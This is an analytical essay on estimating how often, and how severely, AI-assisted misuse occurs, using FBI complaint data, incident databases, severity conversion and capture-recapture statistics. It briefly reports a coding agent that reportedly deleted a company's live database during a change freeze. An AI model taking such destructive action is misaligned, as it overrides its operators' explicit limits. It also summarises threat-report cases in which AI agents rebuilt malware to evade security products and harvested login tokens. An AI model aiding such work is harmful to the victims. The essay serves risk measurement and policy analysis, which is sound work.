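The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) is the first edition with a separate AI label. The label covers 22,364 complaints (2.2% of the total) and $893 million in losses (4.3%).

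The label means only that the complaint refers to AI, so it misses cases where victims never realised that a voice was cloned. It would also include a complaint about a fake fund that promised "AI-powered trading", even if the criminals never used AI. This overcounting could be large, because investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the $893 million. The rows for individual crime types add up to only 13,496 of the AI complaints, so a breakdown by crime leaves out two-fifths of them.

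The figures for ransomware, which locks a victim's computers until the victim pays, are even less reliable. Sixteen ransomware complaints refer to AI, and their combined loss is $0. The FBI says its ransomware losses normally exclude lost business, wages and outside repair work, and that some victims report no amount. The $0 therefore reflects missing data, and treating the sixteen attacks as harmless would distort the curve.

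Three laws require, or will soon require, AI companies to report incidents. California's SB 53, the source of the catastrophe thresholds used here, requires large developers to report catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act imposes similar duties and takes effect in January 2027. The EU AI Act requires providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" report to the EU AI Office instead.

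So far, outside analysts have not been able to get a usable count from these laws. Mengesha and colleagues, who reviewed the rules as of May 2026, found no requirement for companies to publish their SB 53 or RAISE reports, or for European authorities to combine or share theirs. They expect little new public data. This limits risk estimation because a count of zero is more informative when reporting is compulsory. If California announced that developers had reported no catastrophic harm in a year, that would be stronger evidence than a news search that found none. While the reports stay confidential, outsiders can't tell whether a year had no incidents or whether the incidents were just not published.

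| Record | Who records | Unit and number | Known exposure | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Company investigators | Selected operations | No matching user count | Typical misuse, other companies' models |
| Guru and colleagues | Company investigators | 832 banned accounts | No matching user count | Bans with little detail, undetected accounts |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Company investigators | 8 case studies | About 850 million weekly users | Cases the company did not select |
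| AI Incident Database | Contributors and editors | 1,460 alleged harms or near harms | None | Events nobody submitted |
| OECD monitor | Software that reads news | 9,218 incidents, 5,312 hazards | None | Events without news coverage |
| MIT tracker | Language model | AI Incident Database entries, with severity scores | None | Same as the AI Incident Database |
| Kumar and colleagues | Researchers | 487 events, campaigns or vulnerabilities | None | Deepfakes, most text-only jailbreaks |
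| FBI, AI label | Victims and FBI analysts | 22,364 complaints in 2025 | US population | Victims who did not complain or mention AI |
| SB 53 and RAISE reports | A few large developers | Not public | Not public | Smaller harms, smaller developers |
| EU AI Act reports | Providers, some deployers | Not public | Not public | Harms outside the legal definition |

### When an event counts as AI-assisted

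Attributing an event to AI requires showing that the attacker used a model and that the model made a difference. Developers can read the attacker's prompts but may see little of what happened to the victim, and victims rarely see the attacker's tools. The *AI Hacking Incidents* database includes events on credible suspicion of AI use, so a stricter rule would produce a smaller count from the same events.

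Criminals' use of AI is, by itself, weak evidence of risk. Suppose crials carry out 1,000 successful intrusions a year, and the share who use AI to tidy up their emails rises from 10% to 60%, but AI does not help them succeed more often. AI-assisted intrusions rise from 100 to 600, and a risk curve based on that count would show a sixfold increase although nobody is worse off. Some real cases may resemble this. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a hacker and a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that tried to use AI to make their existing work more efficient and less prone to error.

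A risk curve should therefore measure uplift, which is the difference between two curves:

F_added(x) = F₁(x) − F₀(x)

Here F₁(x) is the yearly number of events of at least severity x with AI available, and F₀(x) is the number there would have been without it. Epidemiologists use a related quantity, the attributable fraction, to estimate how many cases of a disease are due to an exposure such as smoking:

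attributable fraction = (F₁ − F₀) / F₁

In the earlier invented example, attackers succeeded 45 times with AI and would have succeeded 20 times without it, so AI added 25 of the 45 successes, or 56%. If the records list all 45 attacks as AI-assisted, the analyst counts 25 as added by AI but can't tell which 25, because the fraction describes only the group. The fraction may also change with severity. AI could make small frauds much more common and add nothing to the largest attacks, or do the opposite, so analysts should not apply a fraction estimated from small events to the largest ones without evidence.

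Anthropic assesses uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Greater scale or depth usually means more harm, but an intrusion that takes three hours instead of three days does more harm only if the attackers use the time saved to reach more victims, or if defenders would have caught the slower version.

### Rules for including an event

An analyst could apply these six rules to every candidate before counting anything:

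1. Someone attempted or suffered harm outside a test. Research demonstrations, newly found vulnerabilities and articles about general trends stay out.
2. Someone used AI with the intention of causing harm. Accidents, and attacks in which AI was only the target, go on separate lists.
3. The record states how good the evidence of AI use is. Developers' logs and tools recovered from attackers are strong evidence, an investigator's technical reasoning is moderate, and a victim's suspicion is weak. The analyst runs the estimate with and without the weak cases.
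4. The record names a step that AI made possible, faster or cheaper, and says how the attacker would have managed otherwise. If nobody knows, uplift is "unknown", not zero.
5. One break-in is one incident, however many victims it reaches. A separate break-in at another organisation is a new incident, and several reports of the same break-in become one record.
6. Failed attempts stay in, marked as failed. Unknown losses stay blank, and the date is when the harm began, not when someone published it.

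Two events in Kumar and colleagues' registry show how the exclusions work. In June 2025, researchers demonstrated that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. There is no documented harm to any customer, so rule 1 excludes the event. A month later, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes. Nobody intended the harm, so rule 2 moves the deletion to the list of accidents.

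The fifth rule has the largest effect on the tail. Suppose a breach at one software supplier costs 200 of its customers $200,000 each. Counting the breach once records a single $40 million event, while counting it by victim records 200 small events and makes the curve fall much faster at the high end. Counting it once also matches SB 53, whose thresholds apply to a single incident.

### Two cases from Anthropic's report

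GTG-20006 is Anthropic's label for a suspected Russian espionage operation against Ukrainian and European governments, drone manufacturers and others. It clearly meets the first two rules, and the evidence of AI use is strong because Anthropic observed the operator working with Claude. AI agents checked whether security products had detected the operation's malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected.

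The uplift from AI is harder to judge. Spies replaced detected tools before they had AI, so the clearest gain is speed. Anthropic's findings fit public reporting that links the operator to Midnight Blizzard, an established espionage group. Such a group would probably have attempted much of this anyway, so AI may have added only a modest part of the harm even though it was involved at every stage.

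Under rule 5, this case study counts as roughly a dozen incidents. The operator took mail from at least eight organisations, compromised at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, and stole more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency. Hotel guests whose devices were infected count as part of the incident at the Wi-Fi company. Microsoft also described the hotel technique in a July 2026 report, so an analyst who uses both reports has to merge the overlapping entries.

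GTG-50014 covers several sets of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment to keep it private. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, which counts as one incident. Attackers in the same cluster also used a stolen AI access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. They compromised a French retail chain, which counts as a separate incident. They also probed an identity platform, which counts as an attempt unless evidence of a breach turns up. The attackers broke into an energy company too, and claimed they could control the current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes. The break-in belongs in the data, but the claim should be marked as unverified because it could greatly change an estimate of how close the event came to catastrophe.

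The affiliate that breached the software provider also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. This is good evidence that AI contributed, but to measure the uplift, an analyst would also need to know how many of those tokens a human crew could have taken before someone noticed.

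## Converting money losses and casualties to one severity scale

A frequency-severity curve ranks events by size, so it needs every event measured in the same unit. Misuse records use different units: the FBI counts fraud in dollars, while investigators of a poisoning would count the dead and injured. Without a common unit, an analyst can't say whether a $2 billion cyberattack ranks above or below an attack that kills 80 people, or count how many events were at least as bad as either.

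### Ways to measure severity

The common scale is usually money, because most records of AI misuse already give losses in dollars. Economists convert deaths to dollars using the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental guidance* (2021) bases this value on how much people will pay to lower their own risk of dying. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent, on average, one death. The department currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, according to its page *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis*.

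Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, converted deaths to dollars to compare 174 nuclear accidents. They added $6 million per death to the cost of property damage, clean-up, evacuation and fines. They chose $6 million because it was at the low end of the values that US agencies used. They admit that the method is imperfect and controversial.

Another option is to count deaths. Anterola and colleagues call casualties the natural unit for biological attacks, and point out that converting to dollars would add a "contestable conversion parameter". But a fraud that kills nobody then has a severity of zero, unless the analyst converts its losses into deaths, which requires the same dollar value per death. Health-adjusted life years, which count the years of healthy life that victims lose, also account for injuries and age. Killing 1,000 people with an average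 of 40 healthy years left counts as 40,000 lost years, while killing 1,000 hospital patients with five years left counts as 5,000. This measure depends on the victims' ages, which few incident records give.

Ordinal scores, such as levels from 1 to 5, need the least information. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) favour them in *AI Harmonics* because precise scores are often arbitrary and curators often rate the same incident differently. Ordinal scores rank events by severity but don't show how much worse one is than another.

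An analyst can avoid conversion by using separate curves for money losses and casualties. SB 53 has a separate limit for each. To get the frequency of catastrophes, the analyst adds the frequencies beyond the two limits and subtracts the frequency of events that cross both, for instance 0.02 + 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.06 a year. However, each curve has less data, and neither captures events with moderate harm of both kinds. An attack that killed 30 people and destroyed $700 million of property would cross neither limit, although its total harm would be $1.13 billion at $14.2 million per death.

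### Three events at two prices

If the two limits in California's SB 53, 50 people killed or seriously injured and $1 billion in property damage, are equally bad, they imply a second price of $20 million per casualty ($1 billion ÷ 50). This table applies both prices to three invented events, with the equivalent number of deaths in brackets.

| Event | At $14.2 million per death | At $20 million per death |
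|---|---|---|
| Fraud with $50 million in losses | $50 million (3.5 deaths) | $50 million (2.5 deaths) |
| Cyber event with $2 billion in losses | $2 billion (141 deaths) | $2 billion (100 deaths) |
| Attack with 1,000 deaths | $14.2 billion | $20 billion |

The order is the same at both prices, but the attack goes from 7 times as severe as the cyber event to 10 times.

The dollar value assigned to a death matters more near the legal threshold. At $14.2 million per death, $1 billion corresponds to about 70 deaths, so an analyst reading the converted curve at $1 billion would miss attacks that kill between 51 and 70 people. The mismatch is worse for injuries. If a serious injury counts as a tenth of a death (an illustrative assumption), 51 serious injuries convert to only $72 million but still meet the statutory threshold. It is safer to check each event against SB 53's limits in the original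 units before converting.

Both prices have changed. The earlier draft that the California State Assembly analysed had a limit of 100 deaths, which implied $10 million per death, and the later change to 50 doubled that price. *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (2008) gives the Department of Transportation's first value as $2.5 million, in 1993. The department's values for 2012 and 2025 are $9.1 million and $14.2 million. Deaths and property losses therefore need to be in dollars of the same year, or the curve will give too much weight to one of them.

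### The objection to pricing deaths

Many people object to any exchange rate between lives and dollars because money cannot replace a life and the victims of an attack never agreed to a price. Willingness to pay also rises with income, so using it to set each country's value of a life would make deaths in poor countries count for less.

The usual reply is that the value of a statistical life describes how people trade money against small risks to themselves, as when they pay more for a safer car, and is not a fair price for killing someone. Governments also have to decide which safety measures are worth their cost, and even if they refuse to put a price on a life, their decisions imply one, as SB 53's limits do. An analyst can address the income problem by using the same value for every victim, wherever they live.

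This reply is convincing for road barriers but less so for mass killings. We can't infer from what people would pay to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk whether 1,000 deaths in one attack are worse than 1,000 deaths in separate accidents. An analyst who multiplies the price per death by 1,000 assumes they are equally bad, so anyone who converts deaths to dollars should also publish the number of deaths.

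### How the unit changes the tail

In the simplest kind of heavy tail, called a Pareto tail, the chance that an event reaches severity x is

P(X ≥ x) = C × x^(−α)

where C is a constant and α is the tail index. (How to fit α to data is a separate problem.) In the invented loss table used earlier, each tenfold rise in loss cuts the frequency fivefold, so α is log₁₀ 5, or 0.70.

If we multiply every severity by a constant k, for example to convert dollars into euros, the chance of reaching y becomes C × k^α × y^(−α). The curve shifts sideways, but α stays the same.

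Raising every severity to a power b changes the tail index from α to α/b. Suppose an analyst scores harm as the square root of the loss, so that a loss 100 times larger counts as only 10 times worse. Then b is 0.5 and α rises from 0.70 to 1.40. Under a Pareto model with no upper limit, the average severity is infinite when α is 1 or less and finite when α is above 1. The new scoring therefore makes the tail look much less dangerous, although the events are the same.

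The International Nuclear Event Scale shows how this can happen by accident. Each of its seven levels is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Wheatley and colleagues (2015) found that dollar damage rises only about 2.7-fold per level, so treating each level as a tenfold step raises the damage to a power of about 2.3. Their estimated tail index of 0.55 for damage since 1980 would become about 0.24 on this stretched scale, ignoring the scatter in the data. The scale also stops too early, since the 2011 Fukushima disaster would need a level of 10.6 to fit the trend in damage.

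Combining money losses and deaths at the wrong price per death can bend the curve. Suppose that all the events below $10 million in the invented table are frauds, all the larger ones are fatal attacks, and the right price is $10 million per death. The table below shows the number of events per year at that price, at ten times that price, and at a tenth of it.

| Severity of at least | $10 million per death | $100 million per death | $1 million per death |
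|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| $10 million | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.32 |
| $100 million | 0.32 | 1.6 | 0.064 |
| $1 billion | 0.064 | 0.32 | 0.013 |

At the right price, the frequency falls fivefold at every step. When the price is too high, the curve is flat between $10 million and $100 million, and an analyst could mistake the flat section for a separate class of disasters. When the price is too low, the frequency drops 25-fold between $1 million and $10 million. The estimated frequency of billion-dollar events varies by a factor of 25 across the three columns. The difference between $14.2 million and $20 million matters much less, changing the frequency of fatal attacks above a given dollar value by 27% when α is 0.70.

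A bend caused by the conversion moves when the analyst changes the price assigned to each death, while a real bend also appears in data that need no conversion. In the nuclear data, the four largest radiation releases, which are measured without pricing deaths, lie well above the line that fits the smaller ones. The three costliest accidents also look too large for their line, but the evidence is weaker, with p-values of about 0.1. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) also found outliers in both radiation and cost, and concluded that the largest nuclear accidents form a separate class.

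The safest procedure is to keep dollars, deaths and injuries in separate columns, plot each separately, and then combine them using several different dollar values for a death and for an injury.

### One fraud or ten thousand

The $50 million fraud could have taken $5,000 from each of 10,000 victims. If the analyst counts each victim as an event, every loss falls below the $10,000 at which the invented curve starts, so the curve leaves out the whole fraud. The earlier rule that one break-in is one incident doesn't help, because a fraud campaign may not involve a break-in.

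Allmendinger and colleagues count each harmful event or ongoing episode as one incident, including any later lawsuits and investigations. This removes duplicates well, but it can exaggerate severity. A scam centre that steals $20 million a month would reach $1 billion after 50 months and look like a catastrophe. If the analyst starts a new event every 90 days, the same thefts become a series of $60 million events. Any such cut-off is arbitrary, so the estimate is worth running with several.

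Database entries can also cover very different numbers of victims. Mengesha and colleagues found 12 entries in the AI Incident Database about chatbots that had encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm in 2025, and estimated that these entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Six of the entries were about individual people, so the other six accounted for nearly all of the instances.

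Annual totals are also hard to compare with single-incident limits. Anterola and colleagues compare the harm they expect from a model in a year with SB 53's figure of $1 billion. They warn that their figures add up many kinds of attack over the year, while SB 53's limit applies to a single incident, and they use the $1 billion only as an order-of-magnitude reference. By their illustrative estimate, a model like Mythos Preview would stay below that figure only if safeguards cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows.

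Expected annual harm and the chance of a catastrophe can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose one model leads to 100,000 extra frauds a year at $20,000 each, for a total of $2 billion, but can't cause a catastrophe. Another adds a 1% chance per year of a $50 billion attack. The second model ranks as less harmful by expected annual harm, at $500 million, even though it could cause a catastrophe.

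### Harms that convert poorly

When ransomware shuts down a hospital's computers, some patients may die because treatment comes too late, but their death certificates will list a stroke or an infection. Researchers can compare the number of deaths with the usual number, but chance variation can easily hide the difference. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 seriously ill patients during an outage and would normally expect 40 of them to die. The actual number would typically vary by about six in either direction by chance, so six extra deaths would not stand out. Valued at $14.2 million each, those deaths would add $85 million to the estimated loss from an attack that might otherwise be recorded as a $5 million loss.

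Planners count deaths among the possible effects of cyberattacks. The UK's National Risk Register, for example, includes an attack on a water company that could cause deaths and take months to recover from. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, the register rates the attack's impact as "moderate", a band that allows for up to 200 deaths. Under SB 53, more than 50 deaths would be enough to count as a catastrophe.

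Espionage is even harder to price. The damage from the suspected Russian operation in Anthropic's report may depend on how someone uses the stolen mail years later. Anterola and colleagues' model relies on an estimate of global cybercrime losses that leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. Loss of trust may not come from any single event. People may stop believing phone calls from their bank after thousands of small scams. For harms like these, the analyst should leave the severity blank and list the events separately, because entering zero would make them look harmless.

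### What ordinal scores can support

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* now rates incidents in 13 categories of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the university, used a similar scale in a survey of experts and published its bands:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
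| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

No level covers losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. The $2 billion cyber event and the attack with 1,000 deaths are both at level 4, although the attack is at least seven times as severe when converted to dollars. SB 53's limits also fall in the middle of levels. Attacks that kill one person and 51 people are both at level 3, so an analyst can't count catastrophes from the levels alone.

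Averaging the levels is also misleading. Two frauds of $50 million each average level 3, as do a $5,000 fraud and a $100 billion collapse. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, warn that the tracker's labels are ordered but not necessarily evenly spaced.

Combining levels across categories implicitly puts a dollar value on deaths. At the top of level 3, 99 casualties are paired with $100 million, or about $1 million each. At the top of level 4, the figure is $10,000 each. Mylius (2025), who developed the tracker's classification tool, says in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* that the levels are not meant to be equivalent across categories. The UK Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, by contrast, combines its scores for different kinds of harm into one impact score.

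The scores are more useful within a single category, where analysts can use them to rank incidents and choose which reports to read in full. If the bands have dollar limits, analysts can also plot a rough curve by counting the events above $10,000, $1 million and $100 million. In the June 2026 data that Giudici and colleagues analysed, 1,166 of 1,498 incidents were at level 1 for direct financial harm and only 10 were at level 5.

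The ten level-5 incidents need checking first. If the tracker uses bands like MIT FutureTech's, each of them cost at least $100 billion, which is hard to believe. In early spot checks, Mylius found that about 20% of incidents might have a severity rating one or two levels away from a human's, and that a few were much further off. MIT now reports that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. But level 5 has so few incidents that even rare errors matter. If 1% of level-1 incidents were rated level 5 by mistake, the level-5 count would more than double.

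## Correcting for misuse that goes undetected

A frequency-severity curve drawn from records covers only the misuse that somebody noticed and wrote down. The rest is the undetected share, which criminologists call the dark figure. If this share is u, the real number of events is the recorded number divided by 1 − u, so 100 recorded events imply 200 in all when u is 50% and 1,000 when u is 90%.

A recorded crime can still be missing from counts of AI misuse if the victim didn't realise that AI was involved. The FBI suspects that this is true of many investment frauds. Victims linked only about 7% of their 2025 investment fraud losses to AI, although some of the remaining losses must have come from scams that used no AI.

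### Reported and estimated cybercrime losses

The FBI's complaint centre reported losses of $16.6 billion from 859,532 complaints for 2024. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The second figure is about 30 times the first, but the two measure different things, so the gap doesn't show that 97% of losses go unreported.

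The $500 billion has three parts. The first, about $200 billion for businesses, is based on a British government survey of 2,180 firms. In the past year, 43% of them had suffered a breach or attack, and 16% of those firms had a harmful outcome, losing an average of £8,260 to their worst incident. That is about $726 per firm surveyed. Lukosiute and colleagues multiplied this by 3 to cover each firm's other incidents, by 1.4 million British firms, by 1.8 to add the public sector, and by 32 to scale from the British economy to the world's. They rounded the result up from just under $180 billion.

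Individuals account for another $200 billion, a figure scaled up from a 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults. The last $100 billion is spending on defence. Market research firms put global cybersecurity spending at roughly $200 billion, and Lukosiute and colleagues assumed that half of it goes on prevention and half on cleaning up after attacks.

Several of the multipliers are acknowledged to be judgments. The British survey also provides weak evidence about large losses. It collected costs from fewer than 80 firms with 250 or more employees, so the average could depend on whether the sample included one giant employer.

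The FBI's total, by contrast, comes mostly from American victims and covers mostly money that reached criminals. Anterola and colleagues treat it as a lower bound on losses. A fairer comparison uses direct losses only. Lukosiute and colleagues' figures imply about $275 billion in direct losses worldwide, after subtracting defence costs and $125 billion of business clean-up costs. The world economy is 3.8 times the size of the American one, so the FBI's $16.6 billion scales to $63 billion. Complaints would then capture about 23% of direct losses, leaving 77% undetected, though the uncertainty in the $275 billion makes this very rough.

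The undetected share is probably higher when measured by number of victims. A former head of the complaint centre said that only 10% to 12% of American victims complained in 2016. If unreported losses are as large on average as reported ones, the FBI's figure scales to $630 billion worldwide if 10% of victims still complain, and to $70 billion if 90% do.

The FBI's total for reported cybercrime losses rose by 26% in 2025, to $20.9 billion. Crime may have grown, but a rise in the reporting rate from 10% to 12.6% would have produced the same increase. Lukosiute and colleagues calculate that if AI raised cybercrime by 20%, it would add $100 billion to the annual cost, and they warn that the data are too incomplete to detect such a change directly.

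Some analysts have already adjusted AI fraud figures for underreporting. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) estimated that online scams and crimes cost Americans at least $119 billion in 2024. An update, covered in beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), estimates $148 billion for 2025 and $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud. Both 2025 figures are about seven times the FBI's, so the Federation seems to have applied the same multiplier to every type of fraud. That would be right only if victims report AI fraud as often as other fraud, and if victims who don't report recognise AI as often as those who do.

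### Estimating the total from two lists

Capture-recapture estimates the size of a population from the overlap between incomplete lists of its members. Ecologists use it to count fish by catching some, marking them, putting them back, and seeing what fraction of a second catch is marked.

The same reasoning works for incidents. Suppose there are N incidents, and each has a probability p₁ of appearing on list A and, independently, p₂ of appearing on list B. On average, list A will contain n₁ = Np₁ incidents, list B will contain n₂ = Np₂, and m = Np₁p₂ will be on both. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves N:

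N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

In an invented example, list A has 200 incidents, list B has 150, and 60 are on both. List A therefore contains 40% of the incidents on list B. If list B is a fair sample of all incidents, list A also contains 40% of the total, which is then 200 ÷ 0.4 = 500. Together the lists contain 290 different incidents, so 210 of the 500, or 42%, are on neither list and went undetected.

The formula is unreliable when the overlap is small. Lists of 20 and 15 incidents give an estimate of 300 if they share one incident, 150 if they share two, and infinity if they share none. Chapman's correction reduces the problem:

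N ≈ (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

For the small lists, the estimate is 167 with one shared incident and 111 with two. For the larger lists, it is 497, close to the original 500, with a 95% interval of roughly 417 to 576.

### How lists of AI incidents break the assumptions

That interval accounts only for random variation. It also assumes that the lists are independent, every incident is equally likely to be detected, the analyst matches records correctly, and both lists draw on the same fixed set of incidents.

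Lists of AI incidents are rarely independent. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor both draw on news reports, as Mengesha and colleagues note, so a story that reaches one is likely to reach the other. Suppose 1,000 incidents exist and the lists again contain 200 and 150. Independent lists would share 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.15 = 30 incidents, and the formula would correctly give 1,000. If shared news sources double the overlap to 60, the estimate falls to 500, half the true number. The list sizes and overlap are then the same as in the first example, so an analyst who saw only the lists could not tell the two situations apart, and the interval of 417 to 576 would be far too low.

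Dependence can also raise the estimate. If the editors of one database skipped stories that another already had, the overlap might fall to 15 and the estimate would double to 2,000.

Unequal chances of detection can make the estimate too low even when the lists are independent. Suppose 200 prominent incidents each have a 60% chance of appearing on each list, and 800 obscure ones have a 5% chance. Each list then contains about 160 incidents, the overlap is about 74, and the estimate is 346 instead of 1,000. Nearly all the matches are prominent incidents, which makes the lists look far more complete than they are. Mengesha and colleagues find a similar imbalance in news-based databases, which over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English.

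If list B is a random sample of all incidents, the share of it that also appears on list A is an unbiased estimate of list A's coverage, however selective list A is. For common crimes, a random survey that asks firms about attacks and whether they reported them can serve as list B. But a survey of 2,000 firms will probably miss the rare billion-dollar loss.

Matching errors change the overlap and therefore the estimate. If an analyst fails to link 15 of the 60 shared incidents, perhaps because the databases use different dates or names, the estimate rises from 500 to 667. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository have different scopes and data fields. Company threat reports are even harder to match because they often leave out victims' names. Allmendinger and colleagues matched records to remove duplicates when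 they merged three databases, but did not estimate how many incidents all three had missed.

The reliability of capture-recapture estimates can depend heavily on how records are matched. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, deleted records from AI agents' activity logs and used capture-recapture to estimate the number of actions, which was known exactly from a separate ledger. When records carried exact identifiers, the 95% interval contained the true number about 95% of the time. When Theodoro matched records by what each action did, this rate fell to 40% in one of the two test environments, with no warning in the output.

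Capture-recapture can't count events that have no chance of appearing on any list. In another of Theodoro's tests, an agent performed 86% of its actions through a tool whose contents none of the logs itemised, and the interval contained the true number only 76% of the time. The same problem arises when a spy copies a firm's files with an AI model running on private hardware and is never noticed.

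Finally, the lists must cover the same period. Suppose 100 incidents happen each month and each list records 20% of them, but list A runs from January to June and list B from April to September. Each list has 120 incidents, and about 12 should appear on both, so the estimate is 1,200, although only 900 incidents happened in those nine months. Limiting both lists to the shared months solves the problem if reports of the latest incidents have had time to come in.

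### Using a third list

A third list can reveal dependence between the other two. The table adds a hypothetical police list of 100 incidents to the two news-based lists, in the case where the true total is 1,000 incidents.

| Where the incident appears | On the police list | Not on the police list |
|---|---|---|
| Both news lists | 6 | 54 |
| News list A only | 14 | 126 |
| News list B only | 9 | 81 |
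| Neither news list | 71 | ? |

The police list gives a count of incidents that both news lists missed. Among police cases, the odds ratio between the news lists is (6 × 71) / (14 × 9), or about 3.38, whereas it would be 1 if the lists were independent. If the same ratio holds for incidents the police missed, the number missing from all three lists is 3.38 × 126 × 81 / 54, or about 639. Adding the 361 recorded incidents gives an estimated total of about 1,000.

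Statisticians do this with log-linear models, which express the logarithm of each cell's expected count as a sum of terms for the lists and for dependence between pairs of them. The model has to leave out the three-way interaction, a term that would let the dependence between two lists vary with whether a case is on the third. Statisticians can't test whether leaving it out is justified using only the seven known cells. The estimate is also sensitive to small changes in the counts. If the top-left cell had been 3 or 9 instead of 6, the estimate would have been 678 or 1,322.

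A simpler option is to merge the two news lists and compare the result with the police list. The merged list has 290 incidents, 29 of which are among the 100 on the police list, so the estimate is 290 × 100 / 29, or 1,000. The same changes to the top-left cell would move it only to 1,071 or 943. But merging works only if the police list is independent of the news, and journalists get many of their crime stories from the police.

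An independent data source of a different kind can matter more than the choice of model. Theodoro also ran a live test in which two kinds of activity log lost records during the same outages. Comparing those logs with a record of the system's final state produced an interval that contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 usable runs, while using the two logs alone did so in only 10.

Analysts who doubt their model can settle for a minimum. The statistician Anne Chao derived a lower bound from the number of incidents on exactly one list (f₁) and on exactly two (f₂). With t lists and S different incidents recorded, it is:

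N ≥ S + (t − 1)/(2t) × f₁² / f₂

In the table, 278 incidents appear on exactly one list (f₁) and 77 on exactly two (f₂). When many incidents appear on only one list, many others probably appear on none. The bound adds an estimated 335 unlisted incidents to the 361 listed ones, for a total of at least 696. It allows some incidents to be harder to detect than others, but it can be too high if incidents on one list are less likely to appear on the others.

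### When larger events are easier to detect

An analyst who estimates total misuse correctly may still get the tail wrong, because detection usually depends on severity. The FTC (2025), the US consumer protection agency, cites a study that compared the customer records of nine fraudulent businesses with complaints. Victims complained in 2.0% of instances where the average loss was under $1,000, and in 6.7% where it was higher.

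None of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, yet losses of that size make up 93% of the money in the FTC's complaint database. Nobody knows how often victims of these large frauds complain, so the agency's two estimates of what American consumers lost to fraud in 2024 differ sixfold. The estimate is $195.9 billion if 6.7% of those victims complain and $31.3 billion if all of them do.

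The effect on the tail index is easy to derive. When the real frequency of events above size x is proportional to x^(−α), the number of events close to size x is proportional to x^(−α−1). If the chance of detection grows as x^β, the number of recorded events close to size x is proportional to

x^β × x^(−α−1) = x^(−(α−β)−1)

The records therefore have a tail index of α − β. If the true index is 1.5 and detection grows as x^0.5, the recorded index is 1.0. Such growth is plausible. If the average losses in the FTC's two groups differed tenfold, which is a guess, the rise from 2.0% to 6.7% would imply a β of about 0.5.

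When event size increases a thousandfold, the real frequency falls by a factor of 1,000^1.5, or about 32,000. An index of 1.0 predicts a fall by a factor of only 1,000, which overstates the frequency of the larger events about 32-fold. The figures below are invented and assume that 2% of $10,000 events are detected.

| Loss of at least | Real events per year | Records scaled up to the right total | Records without scaling |
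|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 300 |
| $100,000 | 316 | 1,000 | 30 |
| $1 million | 10 | 100 | 3 |
| $10 million | 0.32 | 10 | 0.3 |

An analyst who corrects the total but not the slope predicts ten $10 million events a year instead of one every three years. The raw records give a more accurate estimate at that size, because detection has risen to 63% for events that large and few of the largest events are missing. Multiplying the whole curve by a single factor for undetected misuse can therefore make the estimate of catastrophes worse.

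Lukosiute and colleagues describe a real case of records that over-represent large events. In 2018, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, modeled potential losses using about 900 cyber incidents from a commercial database. Businesses were in the database because their incidents had been unusually costly, but the model assumed that every business in a sector lost the same fraction of its revenue as they did. This produced an estimate of $22.5 trillion, about 22% of the world economy. People have cited RAND's figures as measurements of actual losses, though RAND did not set out to measure those.

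More severe misuse can also be harder to detect, which makes the tail of the severity distribution look thinner than it is. Skilled spies, for example, cause serious damage and hide it well. The FBI's complaint data also omit ransomware attacks that companies report directly to its field offices, which may include some of the largest.

The usual remedy is to fit the slope only above a size at which detection is nearly complete. In the invented example, detection reaches 100% at $25 million, and the records above that have the correct index of 1.5. But only 0.08 such events happen per year, or about one every twelve years, which is too few to fit a slope. Analysts therefore have to use a lower cut-off and accept some missing events to get enough data. They can check for incomplete detection by raising the cut-off in steps. If the fitted index keeps climbing, detection may still be improving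 with size.

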